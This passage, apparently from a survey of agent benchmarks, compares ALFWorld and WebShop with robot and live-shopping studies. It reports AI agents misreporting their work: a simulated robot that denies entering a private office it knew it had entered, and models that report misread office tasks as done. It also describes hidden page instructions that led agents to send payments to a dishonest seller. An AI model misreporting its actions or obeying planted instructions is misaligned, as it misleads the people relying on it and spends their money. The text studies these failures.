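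RoboDojo is an unfavourable test of planning because its tasks demand precision and the small model was weak at them. A planner can do more with a better controller. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes, from simulated tasks, that general-purpose agents are good enough for manipulation tasks that mainly require deliberate planning.

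A fixed set of actions can also limit a capable model. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests when it chose from ready-made motions using text descriptions, much as an ALFWorld agent does, but 90% of the time on the harder test when it acted directly on camera images. The text descriptions may have left out visual details the model needed.

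These results don't give a single percentage for planning, because its share of the difficulty varies by task. Planning is a small part of fetching and placing a known object, which covers much of ALFWorld, and current models' failures there come mostly from perception and movement. Planning is a larger part of longer household jobs, but ALFWorld tests only part of it, since an agent has to decide where to look and in what order to act but never where to stand.

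GPT-6 Astra failed at that in a simulated apartment that the same researchers built. To make breakfast, it had to take bacon from the fridge. It pulled the door open and held it with one arm, but from where the robot stood, the door blocked its other arm. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. In ALFWorld, an agent opens the fridge with the text command "open fridge 1" and doesn't have to control any of these movements.

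### Noticing and repairing mistakes

ALFWorld accurately reports whether each command worked, and the episode ends as soon as the goal is met. A robot has to judge for itself whether an action worked and whether the task is finished. In one task in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model had to hang a mug on a peg. It saw the handle overlap the peg in its camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. In another task, it had already put away a laptop and hung headphones on their stand, but it went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off.

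Noticing and correcting mistakes makes a large difference. When the researchers allowed ten times the usual number of steps, success on RoboDojo roughly tripled. Extra steps helped less in a benchmark of long navigation tasks, where the model could lose track of its plan and wander. Extra steps also can't undo a spill. In one episode the model tipped over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but the liquid was already on the table.

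Earlier models had the same difficulty. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a finding from PARTNR, a benchmark in which agents work together on household tasks, that leading models failed at keeping track of tasks and recovering from errors. ALFWorld gives agents practice in keeping track of tasks, since they have to remember which cabinets they have checked. It offers little practice in recovering from errors, because the objects never slip, spill or break.

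On real robots, even a recoverable mistake takes up time. GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run on the humanoid deliberating, and a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour. If a gripper pressed too hard on a table, a protective stop usually ended the attempt, and on one robot an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. ALFWorld counts steps rather than minutes, so an agent can deliberate for any length of time before each command.

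### Mess, damage and danger

In the worked example of the hot apple, the agent opens the fridge at its second command and never closes it. The task still counts as a complete success, because the goal requires only that a hot apple be in the fridge. ALFWorld does not penalize an open door, and its rules cannot represent a broken plate or a wet floor.

More realistic simulators can share this weakness. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of long household activities, also defines success as a list of facts that must be true at one moment. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that its bacon-cooking task can succeed with the stove still on, and that burnt bacon counts as cooked because it once reached the right temperature.

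In the apartment built for that study, GPT-6 Astra left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes while putting groceries away. The door was closed by the end, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed this. In other episodes, the robot knocked objects off a desk while moving a book, and let a sink overflow because it kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn. It also charred an egg. The model had correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds. These are a few selected episodes, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

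The researchers propose rules that apply throughout an episode, such as "close the fridge within a minute of opening it" and "turn off an empty burner within two minutes". ALFWorld could easily adopt a version of the first rule, since its list of facts already records whether each door is open, but the second would need a clock.

An agent can cause harm by doing what it was asked to do. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first through written descriptions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and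 colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results aren't estimates of how often robots would do such things in real homes. They attribute much of the difference to the models' poor understanding of the robot's surroundings, which the written descriptions had spelled out.

*SayDo* (2026) also found that a model's safety in chat did not predict its safety when it controlled a simulated robot. The paper uses eleven tasks set in laboratories and homes, each with a hidden hazard. It presents each task in six ways, from a single chat question to full control of the robot. In a typical task, the model is asked to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box.

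The largest of these tests is LBJ-Bench, from *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), with 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones for comparison. Some instructions state the danger, while others sound harmless and only the image shows it. For example, closing a microwave can harm a cat sitting in the door's path. Twelve of the systems tested were general models that take in text and images and call tools to move the robot. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

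An ALFWorld agent gets no practice at this kind of judgment. Every task is safe, and an agent that refused one would score the same as an agent that failed. Training that rewards only completion could even make an agent more harmful, as the other eight systems in *Look Before You Jump In* suggest. These models, built specifically to control robots, almost never refused, and they did little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. After the researchers trained them to do the tasks, the models did more harm.

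## From WebShop to live shopping sites

Moving from a simulator to the real world is a smaller change for a shopping agent than for a household agent, because Amazon's site, like WebShop, consists of pages with text and buttons. In 2022 Yao and colleagues tested their WebShop agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training, and the agents succeeded about as often on Amazon as in the simulator. But the agents received only a simplified version of each site and never bought anything.

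### The test on Amazon and eBay

The agents attempted 100 requests from WebShop's test set. At each step, scripts fetched the real page, extracted details such as the title, price and options, and rebuilt them as a WebShop page. The agent read this page as plain text, with the usual list of buttons. The scripts then turned the agent's choice into the address of the next real page.

Only searches and visits to product pages reached the real site. The scripts intercepted every click on a size, a colour or "Buy" and used it only for scoring. The agents therefore never filled a cart, gave an address or paid. The scripts also left out anything that WebShop pages don't include, such as advertisements.

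In one episode on Amazon, the imitation-trained agent had to find white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. It opened a product, read its features, went back and searched again, much as it might have in WebShop. It then chose white and bought a set of shades whose title gives the size as 36 by 72 inches.

Yao and colleagues scored the live episodes by hand, using WebShop's reward formula. The table gives the success rate followed by the task score.

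| Buyer | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule that buys the first result | 9.6% / 45.6 | 19% / 45.8 | 7% / 31.7 |
| agent trained by imitation | 29.1% / 59.9 | 27% / 61.5 | 21% / 58.2 |
| agent trained by imitation, then RL | 28.7% / 62.4 | 25% / 65.9 | 21% / 62.3 |
| people (experts in WebShop) | 59.6% / 82.1 | 65% / 88.2 | 40% / 79.7 |

### How much skill carried over

With 100 requests, a success rate of 25% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. On Amazon, the RL agent's success rate was 6 points higher than the simple rule's, but the standard error of that difference is also about 6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On eBay, the agent led by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference.

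The task scores are stronger evidence. The RL agent scored 20 points higher than the rule on Amazon and 31 points higher on eBay. Because every reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of the Amazon gap is at most about 7 points. The trained agents were better than the rule at finding roughly the right product on both sites.

The comparison with the simulator is less certain. The RL agent's success rate was 3.7 points lower on Amazon than in WebShop, but with samples of this size the true change could be anything from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 13.

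The scoring method also changed, from a program in WebShop to people on the live sites. This may explain why the rule's success rate doubled on Amazon. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to Amazon's better search engine, but the products the rule bought there matched fewer of the requested tags than in WebShop (45.6% against 66.6%) and scored lower for product type. The rule never selects a size or colour, yet it earned 38% of the credit for options on Amazon. The scorers probably gave credit when the first result happened to be the right version. If they were equally generous to the agents, using the same scoring method in both settings would show a larger drop from simulator to live site.

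Amazon was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because WebShop's products came from Amazon and the requests were based on those products. eBay differed more from WebShop. It didn't allow some of WebShop's categories, such as food, and its search engine sometimes returned nothing for a long request. People also did much worse on eBay, so the agents' lower success there is probably partly because some requests were hard or impossible to fulfil.

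RL training in WebShop made the agent better at matching tags but worse at selecting options, and this weakness also carried over to live sites. On Amazon, the RL agent scored 71.6 for tags and 47.0 for options, while the imitation-trained agent scored 60.7 and 53.7. The pattern was the same on eBay. This is good evidence that the simulator shaped how the agents behaved there.

The agents of 2022 could hardly shop before training, so it was reasonable to compare them with a simple rule. A modern language model can already shop, so measuring what WebShop training adds on Amazon would require running the same model there with and without that training.

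### What current agents achieve on live sites

Newer benchmarks let agents use live sites directly, without scripts that turn each page into a familiar format. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 shopping requests in five categories, including books, electronics and fashion. The researchers started with 50 requests from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o vary them and add conditions, such as a minimum customer rating, free delivery or the lowest price. The finished requests average 62 tokens, compared with 18 in WebShop.

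The best agent, Browser Use, succeeded on 32% of them. Agents often failed to use filters and sorting, and one couldn't set a price range because it had no way to drag a slider. WebShop has no filters or sorting, so an agent can't practise using them there. These results are from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of all tasks and 10 of the 16 shopping tasks. GLM-5 completed five shopping tasks and GPT-5.4 completed one. With only 16 shopping tasks, Sonnet's true success rate in shopping could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

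Some of Sonnet's failed runs nearly succeeded. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, it put the right kinds of product in the cart, went to the checkout and stopped partway through typing the street address. In a sample of 26 failed runs, seven ended just before the final step.

Agents score much higher on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites that covers shopping, travel, finance and government services. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced it, found that most agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. In Princeton's *SeeAct* results, that agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks when paired with GPT-5. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a software vendor's tracker, lists higher reported scores for newer agents, with the highest at least 88.2%. These scores combine shopping with other tasks, so they don't show how well the agents shop.

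Clicking and typing are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for several models on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the models saw only as screenshots. The models lost points mostly by misreading the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway. Unlike office programs, live shops change their stock and prices, so these scores can't replace a new test on them.

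### Who decides whether a task succeeded

A live shop doesn't return a reward, so a person or another AI model has to judge each attempt.

| Benchmark | What the judge examines | When an attempt counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShop | screenshots and the agent's answer | every requested attribute, filter and sorting order is right |
| Online-Mind2Web | the task, the agent's actions and up to 50 screenshots | a person or an AI judge called WebJudge decides that the task is complete |
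| ClawBench | a recording of the run, a human's run of the same task and any final submission | an AI judge finds the outcome equivalent to the human's |

The choice of judge can change a score by more than ten percentage points. On Online-Mind2Web, Steel.dev lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% when people judged its runs and 64.7% when WebJudge did. For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, the scores are 69.0% and 57.3%. Human judging is expensive, though. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers it at $3,500 for all 300 tasks.

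The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, asks everyone to use the same model, o4-mini, as the judge to help keep automatic scores comparable. It also asks them to give the judge the agent's actions but not its statements, presumably because those statements could lead the judge to pass an agent that failed.

ClawBench checks purchases more directly. When the agent submits an order, a program captures the data and blocks the submission before it reaches the shop, so the benchmark can check the address and items without anyone paying. But the judge also passes some agents that stop at an approved point before submission. Across all eight models, it passed 215 runs, but the program intercepted a final submission in only 111, so at least 104 of the passes came from runs without one.

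Zhang and colleagues compared their AI judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The two agreed on 93% of tasks for Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4, but almost all of the agreement on GPT-5.4 was about obvious failures. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs and the reviewers passed 13, and with those counts, 85% agreement is possible only if they never passed the same run.

Comparing an agent's run with a human's can also introduce errors. One task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet 4.6 put exactly these items in the cart, but the analysis lists this as the wrong product because the human had ordered two boxes of ten. The analysis was still right to count the run as a failure, since the agent never placed a valid order.

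A newer version of the benchmark reports the two steps separately. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, its one listed agent made the right kind of final submission in 48% of 130 tasks, but only 18% of its runs also had the right contents, so its submissions often contained errors.

### Why live results are hard to repeat

A live site can change between two tests as products sell out, prices move and designers rearrange pages. Shops also show different visitors different versions of a page, which may depend on the agent's location or account. If one agent runs in March and another in June, a difference in their scores may come from changes to the sites.

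Repeating a test often enough to average out such differences is expensive. ClawBench tasks cost an average of $7.51 each with Sonnet 4.6, or about $1,150 for one pass through the benchmark. The software that connects a model to the browser also affects the result. In ClawBench, GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and its median run had four browser actions. With other software or another prompt, it might have continued for longer.

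### Copies of real shops

A copy of a live shop can give researchers both realistic pages and repeatable results if agents behave the same way in it as in the original. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such copies at the e-commerce company Shopify. AI agents first explore a live shop and describe its menus, filters, pages and catalogue. Other agents then write the code for a working shop from that description, while a checker opens the pages and reports faults.

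For the main comparison, the researchers copied three real shops, including their product data. An agent running on GPT-5 tried matching tasks three times each in the original shops and their copies, and another instance of GPT-5 judged the results. The agent succeeded in 72.7% of attempts in the real shops and 72.4% in the copies, and it took almost the same number of steps in both.

| Type of task | Real shops | Copies |
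|---|---|---|
| find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| find a similar product | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| complete a long shopping trip | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |

The results by task type have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is encouraging, but it comes from only seven types and mostly reflects that the same types were easy or hard in both settings. Differences between task types also cancel out in the near-identical overall rates. Filtering and policy lookup were easier in the copies, which have cleaner code and shorter policy pages, while long shopping trips were harder.

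The differences in policy lookup may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with nine attempts at each type of task (one task per shop, run three times). If so, GPT-5 found the shipping policy once in the real shops and twice in the copies.

In 26.8% of matched runs, the agent succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. Some of these mismatches would occur even if the copies were perfect, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats the task in the same shop. Savadikar and colleagues conclude that the copies test the same skills at similar difficulty but are not replicas. A copy can therefore show roughly how often an agent will succeed in the real shop, but it can't reliably predict the result of a single attempt.

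This is stronger evidence than WebShop's live test, because the tasks and judging method were the same in both settings. But it covers only three shops, and most of the tasks end at the shopping cart.

### What newer simulated shops add

WebShop has one shop and one kind of task. Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four electronics shops for *WebMall* so that agents could practise comparing offers. They wanted a repeatable alternative to live benchmarks such as DeepShop and ShoppingComp. ShoppingComp includes requests where the buyer's safety depends on the choice of product.

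| Feature | WebShop | WebMall | ShopGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | one | four, with different layouts | one per task, with new shops generated as needed |
| Products | 1.18 million from Amazon | 4,421 offers from many real shops | invented products, or real ones in copies |
| Finding products | search only | search and category menus | search, collections, filters and sorting |
| Buying | one "Buy" button | cart, then checkout with address forms | cart |
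| Tasks | 12,087 requests written by people | 91 tasks written by experts | 224 generated tasks in the main tests |
| Price | must be below a limit | often must be the lowest in any shop | can be a condition or a sorting order |
| Scoring | formula with partial credit | exact set of correct offers, with partial measures reported separately | AI judge, success or failure |

WebShop still has many more products and tasks, and its program scores a purchase instantly. Both help with RL, where an agent needs thousands of different requests. WebMall's 91 tasks are enough for a test but few for training.

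On WebMall, GPT-5.4 had more difficulty finding and comparing every relevant offer than operating the shop. It completed every task that involved only adding products to a cart or checking out. With its best set-up for each group of tasks, it completed 69% of searches for specific products, 64% of searches with vague requirements and 63% of searches for the cheapest offer. The scoring is strict, since an agent that finds four of five matching offers fails the task.

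The same model completed every checkout in WebMall but only one of ClawBench's 16 live shopping tasks. Much of that gap must come from the model often stopping early in ClawBench, and some from the live sites' defences against automated visitors. Even so, its WebMall checkout results were a poor guide to how it would do at real checkouts.

An agent's performance also depends on how it sees a page. GPT-5.4 did best when it could read the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels. With screenshots alone, it completed 37% of the searches for the cheapest offer. WebShop's plain-text pages give agents a similar advantage.

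### Training on many websites

An agent that trains in one shop may learn habits that work only there, so some researchers now train on many sites. *OpAgent* (2026) describes an agent trained by RL on live websites. Live sites don't provide a reward, so it comes from a set of fixed rules and WebJudge, the AI judge from Online-Mind2Web. The researchers tested the agent on WebArena, a group of simulated sites that includes a shop. It solved 38.1% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, more than earlier single-model systems. A larger system that divides the work among specialised roles reached 71.6%.

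The result shows that RL on live sites is possible and the resulting agent can work on other sites. But the comparison with other systems can't show how much the live training contributed. An AI judge is also a risky source of reward, because RL will reinforce any attempt the judge wrongly passes.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison, though it used imitation rather than RL. The researchers' program explores real websites and builds working copies that can be reset. It had made 244 by October 2026, at an average recorded cost of $2.63 each. The researchers collected 5,856 successful agent runs in such copies and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate them. The model's results on three benchmarks made by other teams rose by 6 to 13 points.

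These gains are larger than the average gain of 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found when they trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a larger gain makes sense because websites share conventions such as menus, forms and search bars, whereas ALFWorld and WebShop share almost no commands. Variety among the training sites may also help, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

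A copy of a website can look right but work badly. Human reviewers compared 14 pages that *WebAnything* had copied automatically, across five sites, with copies that people had helped to build. They preferred the automatic copies in 12 cases and rated the other two as ties. But the automatic copies passed every functional test for only 63% of the features checked, compared with 77% for the copies people had helped to build. An agent that trains in an automatic copy may learn that a button does nothing, even though it works on the real site.

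Speed is no longer a serious barrier to reinforcement learning in realistic simulated shops. In an early trial, Savadikar and colleagues ran 192 attempts in their simulated shops in about 25 minutes. At that rate, a long training run of 32,000 attempts would take almost three days. Generating a new shop costs about $60, so researchers could train an agent in dozens of shops and keep others for testing.

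## What real purchases involve that WebShop leaves out

Even an accurate copy of a shop's pages leaves out much of a real purchase. A real shop may block the agent, reveal part of the price late or promote one product over another. The customer may not have told the agent everything that matters, and a wrong purchase costs money.

### Getting into the shop

In WebShop, the agent can open every page without logging in or passing a check for automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often real merchants let agents in, using the same task at different merchants. The study used two automated visitors that openly identified themselves: a simple page-fetching program and a browser running without a screen.

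In September 2026, researchers sent two test visitors to the home pages of 555 merchants. Neither visitor could read the page at 105 merchants (19%). This happened at 8% of sports and venue sites and 29% of retail sites. The sample favours large brands, and search or product pages may have different defences. The researchers also sent no undisguised human visitor or undeclared program for comparison, so they can't tell whether a site was blocking agents in particular.

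They studied four large merchants more closely, and three blocked both visitors from their offer pages. All three allowed an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, so an agent's access depends partly on how it reaches the site.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over this second kind of access. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report, and won a temporary ban in March 2026 under US and California computer-crime laws.

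On August 4 an appeals court lifted the ban. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

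Amazon tried again to have the assistant banned, but on September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The ruling may not protect an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its developer's own servers.

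### A price that isn't final

WebShop compares one listed price with the customer's limit. On a real site, an agent can read every relevant page and still not know the total price.

In a second test, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used the same task at 330 merchants, nearly all retailers. The agent had to buy one item for delivery to a New York address, for a total of at most 25% above the displayed price. A program using fixed rules could determine the total at only 18 merchants. It failed at 137 because of tax and at 41 because of shipping. At the rest, it could not read the pages or could not decide.

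The true number is probably higher than 18. When an AI model checked 192 of the program's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 62%, and the program had mostly erred by missing terms that the page stated. Still, WebShop gives an agent no practice at noticing when a price is incomplete.

### Pages built to sell

WebShop ranks products by how well their text matches the query, and no seller can pay for a better position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured how much position, labels and wording influence an agent's choice. Their simulated shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels at random and varied prices and ratings, then asked the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person.

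They fitted a standard model of choice to the results:

P(product j) = e<sup>U<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>U<sub>k</sub></sup>

U<sub>j</sub> is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e<sup>1.06</sup>, or 2.9. The table shows the effect on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

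| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

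Sellers can also gain from rewording a description. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by 24 points.

Not all of this influence is harmful. A shop's endorsement may carry real information, and position hardly matters to the customer if the products are equally good. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of the time and so looked equally strong, but the price increases needed to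 offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the changes with the largest effects added no information. Models accepted a higher price for a product described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers than for one described as returned by 1 out of 10.

In some markets, how quickly a seller responds matters more than its position in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants and contractors. Every model accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had strong position preferences in ACES, but showed almost none here when choosing among three identical businesses in a list. So a bias measured in one simulated shop may not appear in another.

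A test needs a known best choice to show that steering leaves the customer worse off. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated marketplaces in which exactly one product is best for each request. Every task has a neutral version and a version with the same products and prices that uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, urgent messages, preselected extras and costs that appear only late in the purchase. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral episodes and 17.3% of episodes with the sales techniques.

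The researchers also tested the techniques one at a time on GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a low level of reasoning, in their general store.

| Techniques in use | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| none | 100.0% |
| sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| ranking that favours the shop's preferred products | 75.0% |
| costs that appear late | 83.3% |
| any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| all eight | 51.7% |

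Sponsored placement did the most damage in *CAVEAT*, whereas the "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product in ACES. ACES measured the label with position held fixed, while sponsorship in *CAVEAT* also moves a product up the page. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the number of episodes in which agents opened it rose from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number in which they bought it rose from 0 to 48.

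Steering works less well on better models. With all eight techniques in use, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a high level of reasoning, bought it 90% of the time. But in a larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the same model bought the best product 90% of the time without steering and never with it. In all 50 steered episodes, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best.

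WebShop may encourage this habit, since its reward doesn't favour the best of several suitable products. Li and colleagues did not test agents trained in WebShop, so this is a guess.

*CAVEAT* is deliberately harsh. Its shops never promote the best product, so its results can't show how often agents buy badly in real shops. But the problem is partly fixable. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the large store rose from zero to 80% when it had to establish the customer's goals before browsing and check its decision before buying.

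People are susceptible to sales techniques too, but agents may be more so. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), who found that manipulative page designs steer agents more readily than they steer people.

### Instructions hidden in a page

WebShop's product descriptions come from Amazon listings that sellers wrote for human shoppers. A page on a real shopping site can also contain instructions for AI agents to buy from one seller or avoid the others. An agent that can't tell these from its user's instructions may obey them.

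Bansal and colleagues tested this in their simulated market, along with ordinary dishonesty such as invented awards and reviews. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to everything they tried. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger hidden instructions in the restaurant market. The two small models also paid dishonest businesses more often when they invented credentials or popularity.

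These models date from 2025 or earlier, and attackers can adapt to newer ones. The threat also extends beyond simulations. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers used such pages, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

WebShop gives agents no reason to distrust a page, because its scoring takes sellers' descriptions at face value.

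### Customers who leave things out

A WebShop request describes a known product in a single message, and the agent can't ask follow-up questions. Real customers often leave the choice open, and then the purchase depends on the model's own tendencies. In ACES, where the customer stated no requirements, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

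Agents also assume priorities that the customer never stated. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol requests with two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and then swapped their order. In 86 of 100 episodes, the agent bought the inspected product that best met the preference mentioned first. It often said that the customer cared about that preference most. The store had one product that was best on both, so the agent should have searched further, or at least asked the customer before making the trade-off.

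Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* describes a training environment where agents can practise asking customers questions. A language model plays the customer and withholds some requirements. The agent can search a catalogue of two million products, fill a cart and send the customer a question. A program then compares the cart with a hidden list, without penalizing the agent for details it had no chance to learn. The environment gets harder as the agent improves.

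| Setting | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| requirements per customer | 2 | 8 |
| how often the customer omits a requirement | 5% | about 80% |
| items that sell out during the conversation | 0% | 50% |

Conversation can be difficult for an agent even when the customer is clear. In one published episode, the customer asks for a charger, an air fryer with a charcoal filter and three tank tops in size XS. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adds a fryer with a bamboo filter and tank tops in XL. The customer points out both mistakes. The agent adds two tank tops in the right size, but leaves the wrong ones in the cart and ignores the fryer. After more reminders, it replies that it can't find a charcoal filter, although that option was in a list it had already seen, and the customer gives up. WebShop would have ended the episode at the first wrong purchase, so its agents never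 have to act on a correction.

The first training run covered only cart building. The model progressed to harder tasks over 300 updates. This is encouraging but doesn't show how the model would handle real customers.

Simulated customers also imitate real ones imperfectly. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, and then had language models play the same people. The models matched the people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the human-model pairs chose the same product. Some mismatch is normal, since a person might also choose differently on a second visit. Still, such simulations look more useful for practising conversation than for learning what individual people want.

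Asking questions also gives an agent a new way to steer the customer. An agent that works for a shop could ask only about features that a sponsored product has. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this risk with synthetic data. It also cites experiments with 2,012 participants, in which persuasion during a conversation led far more people to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did.

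### When "Buy" spends money

In WebShop, "Buy" only ends the episode, and the reward is never below zero. A wrong purchase therefore earns at least as much as no purchase, and this also holds for the all-or-nothing reward common in training. To maximize its expected reward, an agent about to run out of steps should buy something, even if it is unlikely to be the right product.

Bansal and colleagues score purchases in a way that makes mistakes costly:

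utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items, so if they cost $10 on average, a suitable order is worth $20. When the agent spends $10, the customer gains $10 if the order is suitable and loses $10 if it isn't. If the agent's chance of being right is p, the expected gain in dollars is 20p − 10, so it should buy only when p is above one half. WebShop's reward doesn't subtract the price, so there even a 5% chance of being right is enough reason to buy.

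An agent also needs to recognize when no available offer meets the customer's requirements, but WebShop has no reward for rejecting every offer. In the study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, one resort listed a nightly rate without saying whether tax was extra, so the agent couldn't work out the total price. It could still reject the offer, because the customer required free cancellation until the day before arrival and the resort's rules clearly didn't allow that.

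There is some evidence that language models buy too readily. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark based on 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which models asked to predict shoppers' next actions predicted more purchases than the shoppers made. The benchmark tests only prediction, with no money at stake. In 35 of 60 episodes of *CAVEAT*, where agents complete simulated purchases, GPT-5.6 Terra bought a product whose full cost appeared late, although a better choice was available each time.

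It is much harder to find out how often deployed agents make unwanted purchases. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that the records of disputes and refunds belong to merchants and payment processors, and their own study stopped before checkout.

Companies are still working out where customers should approve purchases. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people could buy products inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it scaled this back and returned purchases to merchants' own checkouts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records of what the customer authorized and what is in the cart. A signature can prove that the customer authorized a purchase, but the cart may still not match the original request.

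If the customer later wants a refund, the agent may have little evidence of what the shop promised. At all four merchants in the detailed study, the only record of the terms before payment was the agent's own. One airline stated on one page of its site that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, and on another that part of the fare was not refundable. A confirmation after payment might settle such a conflict, but only once the agent has spent the money.

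Hugging Face's environment does include returns. The agent has to find the right item in a past order, start the return and suggest a replacement, so it can at least practise dealing with a purchase that went wrong.
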